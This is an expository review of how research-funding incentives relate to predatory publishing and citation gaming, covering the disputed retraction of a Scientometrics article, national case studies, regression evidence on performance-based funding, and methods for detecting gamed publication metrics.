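### The retraction and Beall's lists

Beall added Frontiers to his list of publishers in October 2015, pointing to several articles that he thought it should not have published. Macháček and Srholec had doubts about its inclusion. All but four of the 29 Frontiers journals in their data ranked in the top quarter of at least one field by citations. They therefore reported results with and without the publisher.

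This did not satisfy Frontiers. In *Article Retraction Request* (2021), a letter dated 6 May, its chief executive editor, Frederick Fenter, told *Scientometrics* to retract the article immediately. He objected that Beall had worked alone, without an appeals process or expert committee, had written in hostile terms about the whole open-access movement, and had withdrawn the lists himself. Fenter also argued that Macháček and Srholec's treatment of Frontiers undermined their article, because their result did not hold with Frontiers included, and excluding it conceded that the list was unreliable.

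He was wrong about the first half of that. The table above shows the same hump with Frontiers included, and so does the regression, though the hump there is flatter. He had a better case on the second half. An article with "predatory" in its title put Frontiers in a separate column and acknowledged that it looked nothing like the others, but a reader could easily remember the label and forget that qualification.

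According to Retraction Watch's *Authors object after Springer Nature journal cedes to publisher Frontiers demand* (2021), Macháček and Srholec replied that many studies in respected journals, including *Scientometrics*, had used Beall's lists in the same way. The editor, Wolfgang Glänzel, sent the article to new reviewers and then retracted it. In his retraction note, he objected that the regression had no control group, the analysis covered publications in only four languages, and the conclusions about some regions were too general.

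Abramo, Aguillo and colleagues (2022), a group of 27 specialists in the measurement of science, rejected the first two reasons in a letter, *Retraction of Predatory publishing in Scopus*. Observational studies of countries seldom have control groups. Instead, they account for other influences by including variables in the regression, as Macháček and Srholec had done. The four languages were those spoken in the authors' countries and did not refer to the language of the articles. Several signatories had worked with Macháček or Srholec, and one edits the journal that accepted the revised version, but both points are correct and can be checked against the original text.

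The complaint about regions is better founded. The first abstract described Arab, oil-rich and "eastern" countries as particularly vulnerable, based on correlations from a single three-year period. The revised abstract omits that sentence and refers to "suspected" predatory journals. Changes of this size would normally need only a correction, and Ismael Rafols, a member of the journal's editorial board, told Retraction Watch he would have expected one. The retraction has had little effect on how people use the work. Kosmulski (2025) found that most citations of either version concern its content and only a few mention the retraction.

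Beall's lists are easier to defend as a whole than journal by journal. Macháček and Srholec cite a 2013 test in which the journalist John Bohannon sent fake papers to publishers on Beall's list, and four-fifths of the journals that completed the review accepted them. They also cite a 2014 check by Walt Crawford, a critic of Beall, who thought that fewer than 5 per cent of the listed journals looked good as they stood. The lists therefore picked out many bad journals. But a fifth of the journals that completed Bohannon's review rejected the fake paper, and a national percentage could be badly wrong if one country's researchers favoured the journals that Beall had misjudged.

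### Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Russia

Savina and Sterligov tracked national shares from year to year, which a single three-year snapshot can't show. Their wider set of 637 journals combined those on Beall's lists, excluding Frontiers, with those that Scopus had dropped over "publication concerns". *Scientometrics* also published their work, as Marina and Sterligov (2021), seven weeks after Macháček and Srholec's article. Both articles used Beall's lists, so if that were enough to justify retracting one, it would also justify retracting the other.

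| Share of articles in suspect journals (%) | 2010 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 (to November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 2.2 | 17.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 18.7 | 7.9 |
| Indonesia | 11.1 | 12.8 | 17.7 | 28.3 | 32.9 | 35.0 | 30.4 | 18.2 |
| Russia | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| United States | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

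**Kazakhstan** introduced new rules for doctoral degrees in 2011–2012. Candidates needed at least seven publications on their dissertation topic, including one in a journal that was indexed in Scopus or had a Web of Science impact factor. Within about two years, almost half of the country's Scopus articles were in suspect journals. More than a quarter of its 2014 articles were in *Life Science Journal*, which Elsevier dropped that year. The share in suspect journals fell in 2015 and rose again in 2016, when the *International Journal of Environmental and Science Education* published 8.7 per cent of the country's articles. Elsevier stopped indexing 140 of the suspect journals in 2016, and the share then dropped by more than half.

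Savina and Sterligov do not claim that the rule caused the rise, but the evidence for a causal effect is stronger here than in Australia. The rise was very large and followed the rule by about the time it takes to write and publish a paper, and authors moved to other journals when Elsevier removed the ones they had been using. Belarus, another former Soviet republic, had only 0.9 per cent of its articles in suspect journals over 2011–2018, but interpreting that comparison would require knowing what Belarus required of its own doctoral students.

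The later fall is less informative. The Beall lists date from 2016 and the Scopus removals from 2018 at the latest, so any dubious journal that Kazakh authors started using afterwards counts as a good one. As far as these data show, suspect journals did not account for all of the growth. Kazakhstan's Scopus output rose from 272 articles in 2008 to 2,589 in 2017, and about 2,100 of the 2017 articles were in journals not flagged as suspect.

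The Kazakh authorities responded to the problem with more numerical thresholds and recommended "white lists" of journals. Savina and Sterligov doubted this would work, because some suspect journals ranked in the top quarter of their field by CiteScore (Elsevier's measure of citations per document) and so passed.

**Indonesia** is a less clear case. A 2015 regulation required doctoral candidates to publish in an international journal and other graduate students to publish in an accredited one. Under another rule, academics were expected to publish at least one paper every three years in either kind. But the suspect share had already more than doubled between 2012 and 2014, so the 2015 regulation can't have started the rise, though it may have kept it going. There were also too few journals. Savina and Sterligov cite a 2018 *Jakarta Post* article whose headline called for 6,000 new journals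 to publish 150,000 papers. Students who couldn't find room in an accredited Indonesian journal had a strong reason to pay a foreign one.

**Russia** set publication targets for universities through Project 5-100, which followed presidential decrees of 2012. The project supported 21 universities, aiming to get at least five into the top 100 of the world rankings by 2020, and required each to publish more Scopus and Web of Science papers every year. Savina and Sterligov report that articles in suspect journals surged first at some of these universities and that the practice then spread. This sequence is good evidence that the targets contributed to the surge, though figures for each university before and after 2012 would strengthen it.

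Even at the peak, though, more than nine in ten Russian articles were in journals not on the list. Total output rose from 30,801 articles in 2008 to 62,406 in 2017, when only about 2,000 were in suspect journals. Most of the growth therefore took place outside the listed journals, and could reflect more research, more Russian journals in Scopus, or weak journals that nobody had yet identified.

In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the Russian government suspended its requirements to publish in journals indexed in Scopus and Web of Science. The suspension changed the demand for journals, whereas in other cases Elsevier changed the supply by removing them. Its effect is hard to isolate because Western publishers and database companies were withdrawing from Russia in the same months, and some foreign researchers stopped working with Russian colleagues.

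### South Africa and the Czech Republic

South Africa's higher education department pays universities a subsidy for each article in a journal it accredits. By 2017 the subsidy was around 100,000 rand (roughly 7,500 US dollars), while journals at the cheap end of the market typically charged about 100 dollars to publish an article. Authors gain only if their university shares the subsidy or rewards them in some other way.

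Mouton and Valentine (2017), in *The extent of South African authored articles in predatory journals*, examined every article that had qualified for the subsidy between 2005 and 2014. Using a refined version of Beall's classification, they identified 4,246 articles in 48 journals that were probably or possibly predatory. BusinessLIVE's *Bogus academic journals undermine science in SA* (2017) reported their estimate that the department had wasted up to 300 million rand. That is less than 100,000 rand for each of the 4,246 articles, probably because the subsidy was smaller in earlier years. Such journals accounted for more than a quarter of the research output at Mangosuthu, Fort Hare and Walter Sisulu universities.

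De Jager, De Kock and Van der Spuy (2017), in *Do not feed the predators*, collected another 728 articles that South African authors published between 2013 and mid-2016 in just five journals popular in economics and management. Neither case has a period without the subsidy for comparison. Savina and Sterligov quote Mouton and Valentine as calling the subsidy the major driver of the huge growth in South African output since 2005. The department offered every university the same subsidy, so the concentration at three universities suggests that local management mattered a good deal. By 2018 the department was reviewing how it accredited journals, according to the Mail & Guardian.

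The Czech points produced a much smaller effect. Savina and Sterligov estimated that 1.6 per cent of Czech articles appeared in suspect journals over 2011–2018, compared with 0.5 per cent in neighbouring Austria. When IDEA removed Frontiers and another disputed publisher, Impact Journals, from Beall's list in *Pod poklickou Beallovych seznamu* (2017), the share of articles in listed journals fell substantially in most OECD countries but hardly changed in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. This suggests that Czech authors had been using the part of the list that few people defend. In 2017 the government began replacing the points with a system that gives more weight to expert review.

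### Large open-access publishers and special issues

About two-thirds of the "predatory" articles that Macháček and Srholec attributed to advanced economies were in Frontiers journals. Austria, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany were among the heaviest users, relative to their output. In the regression for Frontiers alone, the income coefficients have the opposite signs to those for the rest of the list. Prompt decisions, a good impact factor and a grant that covers the fee would be enough to attract Dutch and Swiss researchers to Frontiers. A graduation rule like Kazakhstan's is unlikely to be the reason they publish there.

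The dispute over large publishers has since moved to special issues, themed collections of papers usually run by an invited guest editor. Scopus and Web of Science admit whole journals, so a publisher can add hundreds of guest-edited papers to one already indexed without applying again. Guest editors have less to lose than the journal's own editors if they accept weak papers. In 2023 the publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles, most of them from special issues.

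National rules matter here because the papers earn the same credit as any others in the journal. Finland's Publication Forum responded by moving 271 journals from Frontiers and MDPI, another large Swiss publisher, to its lowest level from 2025. This cuts the points for an article by 90% if the journal was previously at level 1. If Finnish researchers used these journals partly for the points, their share of papers there should fall from then on compared with that of Swedish researchers, whose universities do not depend on the Finnish levels. If both shares move together, the publishers' own appeal or reputation is the more likely cause.

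### Regional research and the weakness of blacklists

Some critics of Beall argue that his lists punish journals for being poor or foreign. Editors of established journals may have little interest in soil salinity in one Kazakh province or school management in Java, and a modest journal with clumsy English on its website may be the only place that will print such work. Several of Beall's criteria did concern spelling mistakes, dead links and boastful language. Macháček and Srholec also say that poor quality is not a crime, and that the list of publishers, which supplied 287 of their 324 journals, was a coarse one.

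The argument that many of these journals could be serving a domestic readership is strongest for India. Shen and Björk found that 42 per cent of the listed publishers with only one journal were based there, and about 35 per cent of the authors they sampled were Indian. The argument is weaker for Kazakhstan. *Life Science Journal*, *World Applied Sciences Journal* and the *Mediterranean Journal of Social Sciences* have no obvious connection with Central Asia, and a journal that really served Kazakh research should have kept its Kazakh authors after Scopus dropped it. Tracking where authors publish after a delisting is a fairly easy way to test what they wanted from the journal, and it could be repeated in India and Indonesia.

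Blacklists also miss some journals. Beall worked mostly from English-language websites, so the low average share in Spanish-speaking countries, 1.2 per cent, may only mean that he missed low-quality journals in Spanish. Estimates also vary greatly with the list used. Macháček and Srholec's list of 324 journals gives Kazakhstan a share of 17 per cent for 2015–2017, while Savina and Sterligov's wider list gives between 19 and 42 per cent for the same three years. Both lists rank Kazakhstan and Indonesia at or near the top, so the order of countries is more reliable than the percentages.

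Several governments have nevertheless adopted blacklists of their own. Malaysia's education ministry compiled one, and in 2018 China's leadership told the science ministry to do the same. A journal can at least appeal to whoever is responsible for an official list. Researchers who publish a list have no such protection. Savina and Sterligov planned to name their 637 journals so that readers could check them, but the table has been removed from the version now online "for legal concerns", according to a note there.

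## Statistical comparisons across many countries

Macháček and Srholec suspected that evaluation rules pushed researchers in middle-income countries towards weak journals, but they could find data on the rules for only a handful of countries. Other researchers have compiled such data, mostly for Europe, and compared countries that pay universities for results with those that do not. They aimed to measure the overall effect on output and citations, either of which payments could raise through gaming or in other ways.

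### Sorting the countries

Most of these comparisons use science policy researcher Diana Hicks' definition of performance-based research funding. The system must be national or regional, assess the output or impact of finished research, and use the results to allocate government money. This excludes grants for proposed projects and assessments that only give advice. *International Landscape Study of Research and Innovation Systems* (Technopolis, 2019) also distinguishes advisory assessments from those tied to money. Bratti, Cicero and colleagues cite Hicks' count of at least 15 performance-based systems in 2012.

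*Performance-based research funding in EU Member States* (Zacharewicz, Lepori and colleagues, 2019) found that systems that meet the definition still differ greatly in the amount of money involved and in how they assess research, even among countries that all use metrics or all use peer review.

A regression has to reduce this variety to a few codes. Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo (2019), in *Do performance-based research funding systems affect research production and impact?*, sorted 31 countries into four groups, mainly following JRC's *Research Performance Based Funding Systems*, a survey by the European Commission's research centre. All three worked for the Italian agency ANVUR. They put 11 countries in the group with no system, three in a group with a limited one, ten in a group that uses a formula and seven in a group that uses peer review. Their notes also give, for a few countries,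 the share of funding that depends on research performance:

| Country | Code | Start | Share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Peer review | Before 1996 | 27% |
| Finland | Formula | 1998 | 23% |
| Italy | Peer review | 2011 | 17% |
| Norway | Formula | 2003 | 7% |
| Sweden | Formula | 2009 | 3% |
| Austria | Limited | 2002 | 1% |

In the simplest version of Checchi and colleagues' regression, Finland and Austria have the same code once their systems have started. Checchi and colleagues would have preferred to use the share of funding, but they could not find comparable figures for all the countries. Using the same code may matter less than it seems to, since experts in a European Commission exercise reported visible effects at both low and high shares.

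### The equation

Their main equation is

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta x_{it} + \gamma_0 R_{it} + \gamma_1 R_{it}\,t + \lambda t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The result for country $i$ in year $t$, such as the logarithm of its number of papers, is $y_{it}$. The term $\alpha_i$ is a fixed level for each country, so the regression compares Estonia with its own past rather than with the United States. The term $x_{it}$ covers other influences, such as research spending. The indicator $R_{it}$ is 0 before the funding system starts and 1 afterwards. The system's immediate effect is $\gamma_0$, and $\gamma_1$ is the yearly change in that effect. The term $\lambda t$ is growth common to all countries, including growth of the database, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

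The regressions use countries without an evaluation system to estimate how output would have changed without one. If a country's output grows by 60 per cent after it introduces payments, while output in countries without them grows by 45 per cent, the estimated effect of the payments is about 10 per cent more papers (1.60 / 1.45 ≈ 1.10). Checchi and colleagues write that one can "safely claim" an effect when output rises in the country with the reform and not in the other. That is too strong, because the two countries may have diverged for some other reason.

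### Effects on the number of papers

Checchi and colleagues used Scopus data for 1996–2016 and ran each regression in two ways. One assumes that the growth shared across countries is the same every year. The other estimates that growth separately for each year, which better handles years when Scopus added an unusual number of journals.

| Outcome | Steady shared growth | Each year separate |
|---|---|---|
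| Number of papers, at the start | +21% | +14%, not significant |
| Citations per paper (world average = 1) | +0.036, not significant | +0.047, weakly significant |
| Share of papers in the top tenth of journals | +0.4 points, not significant | +0.3 points, not significant |

In the first version, the effect on the number of papers shrinks by 1.2 percentage points a year, so it would be about 12 per cent after six years and zero after about sixteen. Checchi and colleagues describe it as fading "after a few years", but almost no country in the sample had had its system for sixteen years by 2016.

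Their conclusion that payments raise output also depends on the first version. In the second, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 7 per cent to a rise of about 40 per cent, and the estimates for peer review and for formulas are no longer statistically significant either.

The largest increases were in the social sciences and humanities. Six years after a peer review system began, output was about 38 per cent higher in the social sciences and 35 per cent higher in the humanities, according to the first version of the estimates. Checchi and colleagues point out that in many countries these fields are the least open to international debate. Part of the rise may be a change in where scholars published, since those who switched from books in their own language to indexed journals would add to the count without doing more research.

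Earlier comparisons covered fewer countries and did not use this kind of regression. In *University research funding and publication performance*, Auranen and Nieminen (2010) assessed how competitive university funding was in Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom from the early 1980s to the mid-2000s, and compared this with the number of papers each country produced relative to its research spending. They found no straightforward connection between financial incentives and efficiency.

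Auranen (2014), in *University Research Performance*, reports that Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands performed well or improved with relatively little competition, while Norway and Britain improved for a short time as competition increased. Publication points can't explain much of Norway's improvement, because they first affected budgets in 2006. He also explains how papers per unit of spending can mislead. Finland recruited many doctoral students in the 1990s, and because junior researchers publish less than senior ones, Finland may have looked less efficient regardless of its incentives.

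The fading effect has some support elsewhere. *University Research Evaluation and Funding* (Geuna and Martin, 2003) compared evaluation methods in twelve countries, concentrating on Britain, and concluded that the benefits may exceed the costs at first but that returns seem to diminish over time.

### Effects on citation impact and top-cited papers

The estimated gain in citations per paper is about 0.05 on a scale where the world average is 1, so a country might move from 1.10 to 1.15. Checchi and colleagues call this effect permanent, but their estimates by field fit that description poorly. Formula systems had their clearest effects on citations in agricultural and social sciences, and both effects fade at rates that would bring them to zero after about 15 years. Checchi and colleagues are also inconsistent about the cause, crediting the gain mainly to peer review in their results section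 but mainly to metrics in their conclusion.

Gaming could produce a rise as small as 0.05, since Italy's excess of domestic citations alone could have inflated its citation impact by about 6 per cent. Checchi and colleagues' measure of citation impact does not exclude self-citations, so such inflation would appear as better research in their regression.

They found no effect on their third outcome, the share of papers in the top tenth of journals. This share does not directly measure top-cited papers, because many articles in leading journals attract few citations.

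Top-cited papers are the outcome in Sandström and Van den Besselaar (2018), in *Funding, evaluation, and the performance of national research systems*. The authors doubted that spending figures are comparable between countries, so they compared changes. A country's efficiency is

$$E_c = \frac{\text{percentage increase in highly cited papers}}{\text{percentage increase in research funding}}$$

Efficiency can be measured as the percentage rise in papers among the world's most cited tenth divided by the percentage rise in funding, so a 50 per cent rise in such papers with a 40 per cent rise in funding gives 1.25. *Making academics compete for funding does not lead to better science*, a summary for general readers in ScienceNordic, reports that funding explained nearly 70 per cent of the differences in highly cited output among 17 countries. Neither performance-based funding nor more competition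 for grants accounted for the rest. Countries where expert committees regularly evaluated past research did considerably better.

Sandström and Van den Besselaar separated countries whose evaluations affected funding from those whose evaluations did not. Checchi and colleagues could not do this because too few countries in their sample were in the second group. If evaluation alone improves research, the earlier regressions may have attributed that improvement to the payments. But 17 countries is a small sample for testing several explanations at once, and Sandström and Van den Besselaar call their conclusions provisional. The journal published a correction to their article in 2024, which anyone relying on the exact figures should consult.

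Checchi, De Fraja and colleagues (2024), in *How to Pay for Scientific Research*, studied the same 31 countries over the same years. They found modest positive effects on the quantity and prestige of publications and none on influence, their measure of long-term scientific impact. If prestige refers to the standing of the journals, this nearly reverses the 2019 result, which showed a gain in citations but none in top journals. The two studies also share an author, so the choice of measures and methods must account for much of the difference.

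Reviews of this literature support an effect on output more strongly than an effect on quality. The 2019 article's survey of earlier work reports that output has generally risen, though researchers find it hard to separate the effect of the payments from other causes, and that the evidence on quality is mixed. The reviews agree on the direction of the effect on output, but nobody has established its size, and the 2019 regression with separate years makes even the direction less certain than the reviews suggest.

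### Australia in the data

Butler dated Australia's payments for publications to 1995 and the universities' reaction to 1993 or earlier. But Checchi and colleagues date the Australian system to 2002 and classify it as peer review, and Franzoni and colleagues used 2006 as the date for Australia in their study of submissions to *Science*.

Dating Australia's change to 2002 has some basis, since the money tied to publications tripled around then. Classifying the change as peer review is harder to defend, because Australian panels did not begin rating disciplines until 2010. The regression's estimate for peer review therefore includes any effect of the tripled payments. Italy's classification has a similar problem, because citation data largely determined the grades in its first two evaluation rounds.

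A regression can miss a real effect if the policy's start date is set too late. Suppose Australian output rose by 20 per cent relative to other countries as soon as the payments began in 1995, and stayed at that level. A regression with data from 1990 and a start date of 1995 would find the full 20 per cent. Checchi and colleagues' data begin in 1996, after the rise, so a regression on them with a start date of 2002 would find no effect, because relative output would be the same before and after 2002.

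Britain had its evaluation system before the data begin, so it forms part of the baseline for the other countries, together with countries that never had such a system. If British evaluation was still changing output or citations after 1996, that baseline is wrong.

### Trends that began before the policy

The equation assumes that, without the payments, the output of papers would have grown at the same rate in every country. Suppose one country's output grew by 10 per cent a year, against 7 per cent elsewhere, and the country introduced payments halfway through a 21-year period. The version without a fading term would estimate that the policy had raised output by roughly 34 per cent, even if the country's growth rate had not changed. The estimate can also be too low if a government introduces payments because its universities are falling behind.

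Six of the countries with systems are in central and eastern Europe, where research was changing rapidly for many reasons in these years. The group without systems includes five countries from the same region, which makes the comparison fairer, but the model does not include a separate trend for any of them.

Checchi and colleagues tried to control for research spending, researchers and doctoral graduates. In doing so they lost a fifth of the sample, including Norway, the country with the most thorough evaluation of its own, and they had to interpolate to fill gaps in the remaining data. They therefore treated the results as correlations and not as a proper check.

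### Incentives below the national level

Spain serves as a control because the 2019 coding classifies it as having no performance-based system. Yet Spain has paid individual researchers bonuses for articles in good journals since 1989. It also caught up with the other large countries in citation impact between 1996 and 2016, much as Italy did. If the bonuses helped, the control group includes a country that improved because of an incentive, and the comparison will understate the effect of payments elsewhere. Sandström and Van den Besselaar associate Spain's high efficiency in their comparison with stable institutional funding, but the bonuses could also have contributed.

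Italy is coded as having the funding system from 2011, so the regression's estimate of that system's effect also includes any response to the habilitation, which began a year later.

The coding of competition has the same weakness. OECD (2018) observed that the line between competitive and non-competitive funding had blurred, as governments gave long-term competitive grants to whole institutions and tied institutional funding to performance. Sandström and Van den Besselaar counted only project grants as competitive, so the funding that Britain allocates using panels' grades counts as non-competitive.

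Researchers have also tried to measure how free universities are to pass incentives on to their staff, but the results are difficult to combine. *Influence of research funding and science policy on university research performance* (2009), a comparison of five countries over 1987–2006, concluded that the traditional arrangement of universities independent of the state seemed to serve research best. Sandström and Van den Besselaar, by contrast, found a correlation of −0.58 between the autonomy of university managers and efficiency. If all 17 countries entered that calculation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.83 to −0.14.

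Checchi, De Fraja and colleagues found that payments did raise long-term influence in countries where universities had more freedom over hiring and promotion. Both later findings could be true, because managers with more power might get less from each extra unit of funding but still respond more strongly to a national payment. The 2024 result fits the idea that a formula affects researchers mainly through their university's decisions. If so, a single national code averages over universities that pass the incentive on and those that ignore it.

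### From countries to individuals

A national total can't show who changed their behaviour. Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers who publish two papers each, and its output rises by 20 per cent, or 400 papers. The extra papers might come from 400 people who each split one paper in two, or from 200 newcomers who each publish two sound ones. In Norway, evaluators had to use individual records to learn that most of the growth came from people who had published little before.

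Even figures for single universities hide large differences between researchers. *The dangers of performance-based research funding in non-competitive higher education systems* (2018), a study of Italy, reports that a small number of scientists produce much of each university's research. A few very productive people or citation clubs could therefore change a university's score while most of their colleagues carried on as before.

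## How gaming is detected and attributed to a policy

Researchers look for gaming in the records of journals, authors and institutions as well as in national totals, because a few people can distort a university's score. An abnormal pattern in those records is not enough to show that a policy caused it. Two journals may cite each other heavily because their editors made a deal, whatever the national rules are. A policy can also change how a whole country publishes without making any one researcher stand out, so attributing gaming to a policy takes different methods from detecting it.

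### Bunching above a threshold

If a reward jumps at a threshold, people who aim for the reward should land just above the threshold unusually often. Economists first used this idea to study how people respond to tax thresholds. They count the cases at each score, fit a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold, and compare the curve with the actual count just above the threshold.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Publication Metrics Distort Research Effort?*, applied the method to 149,402 papers by authors in Thailand. Many Thai universities base rewards for papers on the journal's quartile in the SCImago ranking, which orders journals by citations within each subject. Chulalongkorn University offers up to 500,000 baht (about 15,000 US dollars) for a paper in a top-quartile journal and up to 300,000 baht for one in the second quartile. Powdthavee fitted the curve to journals between the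 60th and 90th percentiles, excluding those within five percentile points of the 75th, where the top quartile begins.

There was no significant bunching in 2016–2019. In 2020–2025, journals between the 75th and 80th percentiles published about 1,575 more Thai papers than the curve predicted. Powdthavee puts this at 92.4 per cent above the expected number, but the extra papers make up 15.6 per cent of all papers in that band, so the excess is about 18 per cent. The larger figure seems to compare the extra papers across all five percentile points with the number expected in just one.

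A single very large journal ranked at the 77th percentile could produce the same bump even if nobody were aiming at the threshold. The curve can also fit badly. In Singapore, where universities do not pay by quartile, the same calculation showed a significant shortage of papers just above the threshold in both periods. A change in bunching over time is therefore better evidence of gaming than the amount of bunching in any one period.

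### Outlying self-citation rates

Clarivate excludes a journal from its yearly impact factor list if the journal cites itself too much or if another journal supplies too many of its citations, a pattern known as citation stacking. Outsiders can't inspect the underlying data, but Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) repeated the calculation with open data in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* A journal's self-citation rate here is the percentage of the citations counted in its impact factor that come from the journal itself.

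Of 85 cases that Clarivate suppressed for self-citation, 59 were in the top 5 per cent of journals that year, but only 9 were in the top 1 per cent. A cut-off low enough to catch most of them also catches many other journals. Clarivate suppressed about 11 journals a year for self-citation in this period, so if 20,000 journals are large enough to rank, it would suppress seven or eight of the 1,000 in the top 5 per cent. Many of the others probably have an ordinary explanation, such as being the only main journal in a small specialism.

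*Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) presents a free tool that separates an individual author's citations into those by the author herself, her co-authors, colleagues at her institution and outsiders. By default it also treats her co-authors' co-authors as insiders. A researcher with 50 co-authors who each have 50 others could have 2,500 insiders, which in a small field may be nearly everyone with a reason to cite her. The database the tool uses sometimes merges two people with similar names. Alam warns against using the scores for hiring, promotion or funding.

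### Groups that cite one another too much

To find groups of journals that exchange citations, one first has to know how many to expect. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, wrote a program, CIDRE, that sorts journals into blocks roughly matching research fields. It then calculates the expected number of citations from journal $i$ to journal $j$ as

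$$\lambda_{ij} = \Lambda \times \frac{s_i}{S_i} \times \frac{s_j}{S_j}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number of citations from $i$'s block to $j$'s block, $s_i/S_i$ is journal $i$'s share of all citations its block gives, and $s_j/S_j$ is journal $j$'s share of all citations its block receives. Suppose chemistry journals give physics journals 4,000 citations, journal $i$ gives 5 per cent of chemistry's citations, and journal $j$ receives 1 per cent of those to physics. The expected number is 2, so 60 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

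CIDRE counts only citations to the previous two years' papers, because these affect the impact factor. A link from one journal to another is excessive if it has significantly more of these citations than expected and if most of the first journal's citations to the second go to papers from those two years. CIDRE then keeps journals that give or receive at least 15 per cent of their citations through excessive links within a group, and discards groups with fewer than 50 such citations.

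Kojaku and colleagues found 184 groups of journals between 2010 and 2019, including 12 of the 22 groups that the publishers of the impact factor had suspended. Standard methods for finding clusters in networks matched none of the 22. Some of the remaining groups look harmless. Two crystallography journals cited one paper 594 times because their guidelines told authors to cite it if they used the software it describes. Without those citations, the impact factor of the journal that published the paper would have been 22 per cent lower. A yearly bibliography in the *Keats-Shelley Journal* accounted for more than half of the impact factor of seven literary journals.

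Another case is hard to classify. Two surgical journals required authors to cite a guideline on writing case reports, published in a third journal by one of that journal's editors. A new version came out just as the old one became too old to count toward the third journal's impact factor. Authors have good reason to cite a reporting guideline, but the timing also kept the impact factor up. Kojaku and colleagues recommend using CIDRE to aid expert judgement, not to replace it.

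Mohasel Arjomandi then ran CIDRE on open data for 2015–2023, and it found none of 15 pairs of journals that Clarivate had named for stacking. The open data lacked the reference lists of several citing journals, but CIDRE also missed two pairs with good data. In one, 83 per cent of the citations to the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* came through excessive links, mainly from *Optik*. Because *Optik* is large, such links made up under 6 per cent of the citations it gave, so CIDRE dropped it, leaving the smaller journal without a partner.

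Looking only at the receiving journal works better. This version flagged 10 of 28 journals listed for stacking, excluding the two used to design it. It also flagged 3.4 per cent of all journals, which is still about 1,000 over nine years, most of which Clarivate never listed. Some are probably a society's journal and its companion title, which would naturally cite each other.

### Risk scores for universities

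Meho (2025), in *Gaming the Metrics?*, began with 98 universities whose output had grown by more than 140 per cent in five years. In 18 fast-growing universities, the share of papers with a first or corresponding author from the university had dropped sharply. This suggests that they were gaining credit for work led elsewhere. They also had many retractions and many articles in journals that Scopus or Web of Science later dropped for poor standards. Meho combined these last two measures into the Research Integrity Risk Index. In its June 2025 edition the score is

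$$RI^2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{r}{26.82} + \frac{d}{15.35}\right)$$

where $r$ is the number of retractions per 1,000 articles and $d$ is the percentage of articles in dropped journals. The divisors are the highest values among the 1,000 universities that publish most. The top 5 per cent of these universities, with scores of 0.252 or more, get a red flag. A university with the world average of 2.2 retractions per 1,000 articles reaches that level once about 6.5 per cent of its articles are in dropped journals.

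The index gave red flags to 17 of the 18 universities and to none of eight comparison universities. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Meho built the index from measures on which the 18 already stood out. The comparison universities, which included Princeton, MIT and Meho's own employer, the American University of Beirut, had not grown nearly as fast. Since the red flag marks the top 5 per cent, about 50 of the 1,000 universities receive one regardless of how much misconduct there is.

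Retraction rates also depend on publisher and field. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found rates from about 4 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 at Hindawi. At the computing society ACM, 98 per cent of retractions come from a single incident. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Academic Integrity*, found a rate about ten times as high in computer science as in physics. A university with many computer scientists can therefore get a higher score than one with many physicists, even if its staff are just as honest.

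In *Flawed Metrics, Damaging Outcomes*, Iqhrammullah, Rampengan and colleagues (2025) object to the red flags given to five Indonesian universities. They argue that a retraction can show a journal correcting its record responsibly, that databases drop journals without explaining why, and that the two measures should not have equal weight. The index's own figures give the second point some support, since 68 of the 189 journals that Web of Science dropped between January 2023 and August 2025 were still active in Scopus. Iqhrammullah and colleagues also cite the universities' high places in a national ranking of research institutions, but this is a poor defence because articles in weak indexed journals can raise a university's ranking.

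The later version described in the American University of Beirut's *RI²* adds institutional self-citation and compares universities within three broad groups of fields, which partly addresses the problem. Leiden Madtrics' *When Impact Signals Become Noisy* describes the index as an early warning that does not measure misconduct. Meho also calls the study "diagnostic, not causal", as it does not test whether university rankings drove the growth.

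### Comparison countries and synthetic controls

To attribute a pattern to a policy, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. Powdthavee used Singapore as the comparison, where bunching hardly changed after 2019, and subtracted Singapore's change from Thailand's. But about 81 per cent of Singapore's papers were already in top-quarter journals, against 48 per cent of Thailand's, so fewer authors in Singapore had reason to aim for the boundary under any rule. Malaysia's share, 39 per cent, is closer to Thailand's, but its universities also set publication targets. The countries most like the one under study have often adopted similar policies, which makes them less useful for comparison.

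A synthetic control is a weighted average of several countries without the policy, which avoids relying on a single imperfect comparison country. The researcher chooses the weights so that the average follows the treated country's series before the policy began. Suppose the share of papers in weak journals rose from 4 to 7 per cent in a country before it introduced a target, while it rose from 2 to 4 per cent in country A and from 6 to 10 per cent in country B. An equal mix of A and B matches the treated country's rise from 4 to 7 per cent. If the share then reaches 5 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, the expected share in the treated country without the target is 8 per cent. If its actual share is 12 per cent, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points.

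The researcher then repeats the calculation for each untreated country as if it had introduced the policy. If the treated country's gap is no larger than the gaps for the untreated countries, the policy may have had no effect. With ten untreated countries, as in the comparison for Italian inwardness, the treated country would have the largest gap by chance one time in eleven. The method also fails if the untreated countries have hidden incentives, such as Spain's individual bonuses, or if something else affected the treated country in the same year.

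### People and journals with different exposure

Researchers can also compare people within one country. In Italy, comparing academics by rank did not rule out career stage as the reason self-citation rose among junior staff. *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (2021) notes that ANVUR judged 109 of 184 fields by bibliometric indicators and the other 75 without them. A researcher could calculate how much faster self-citation rose among junior than senior staff in each group of fields, then subtract the result for the 75 from the result for the 109. This would remove the effect of career stage if it is similar in both groups, though citation databases cover many of the 75 fields poorly.

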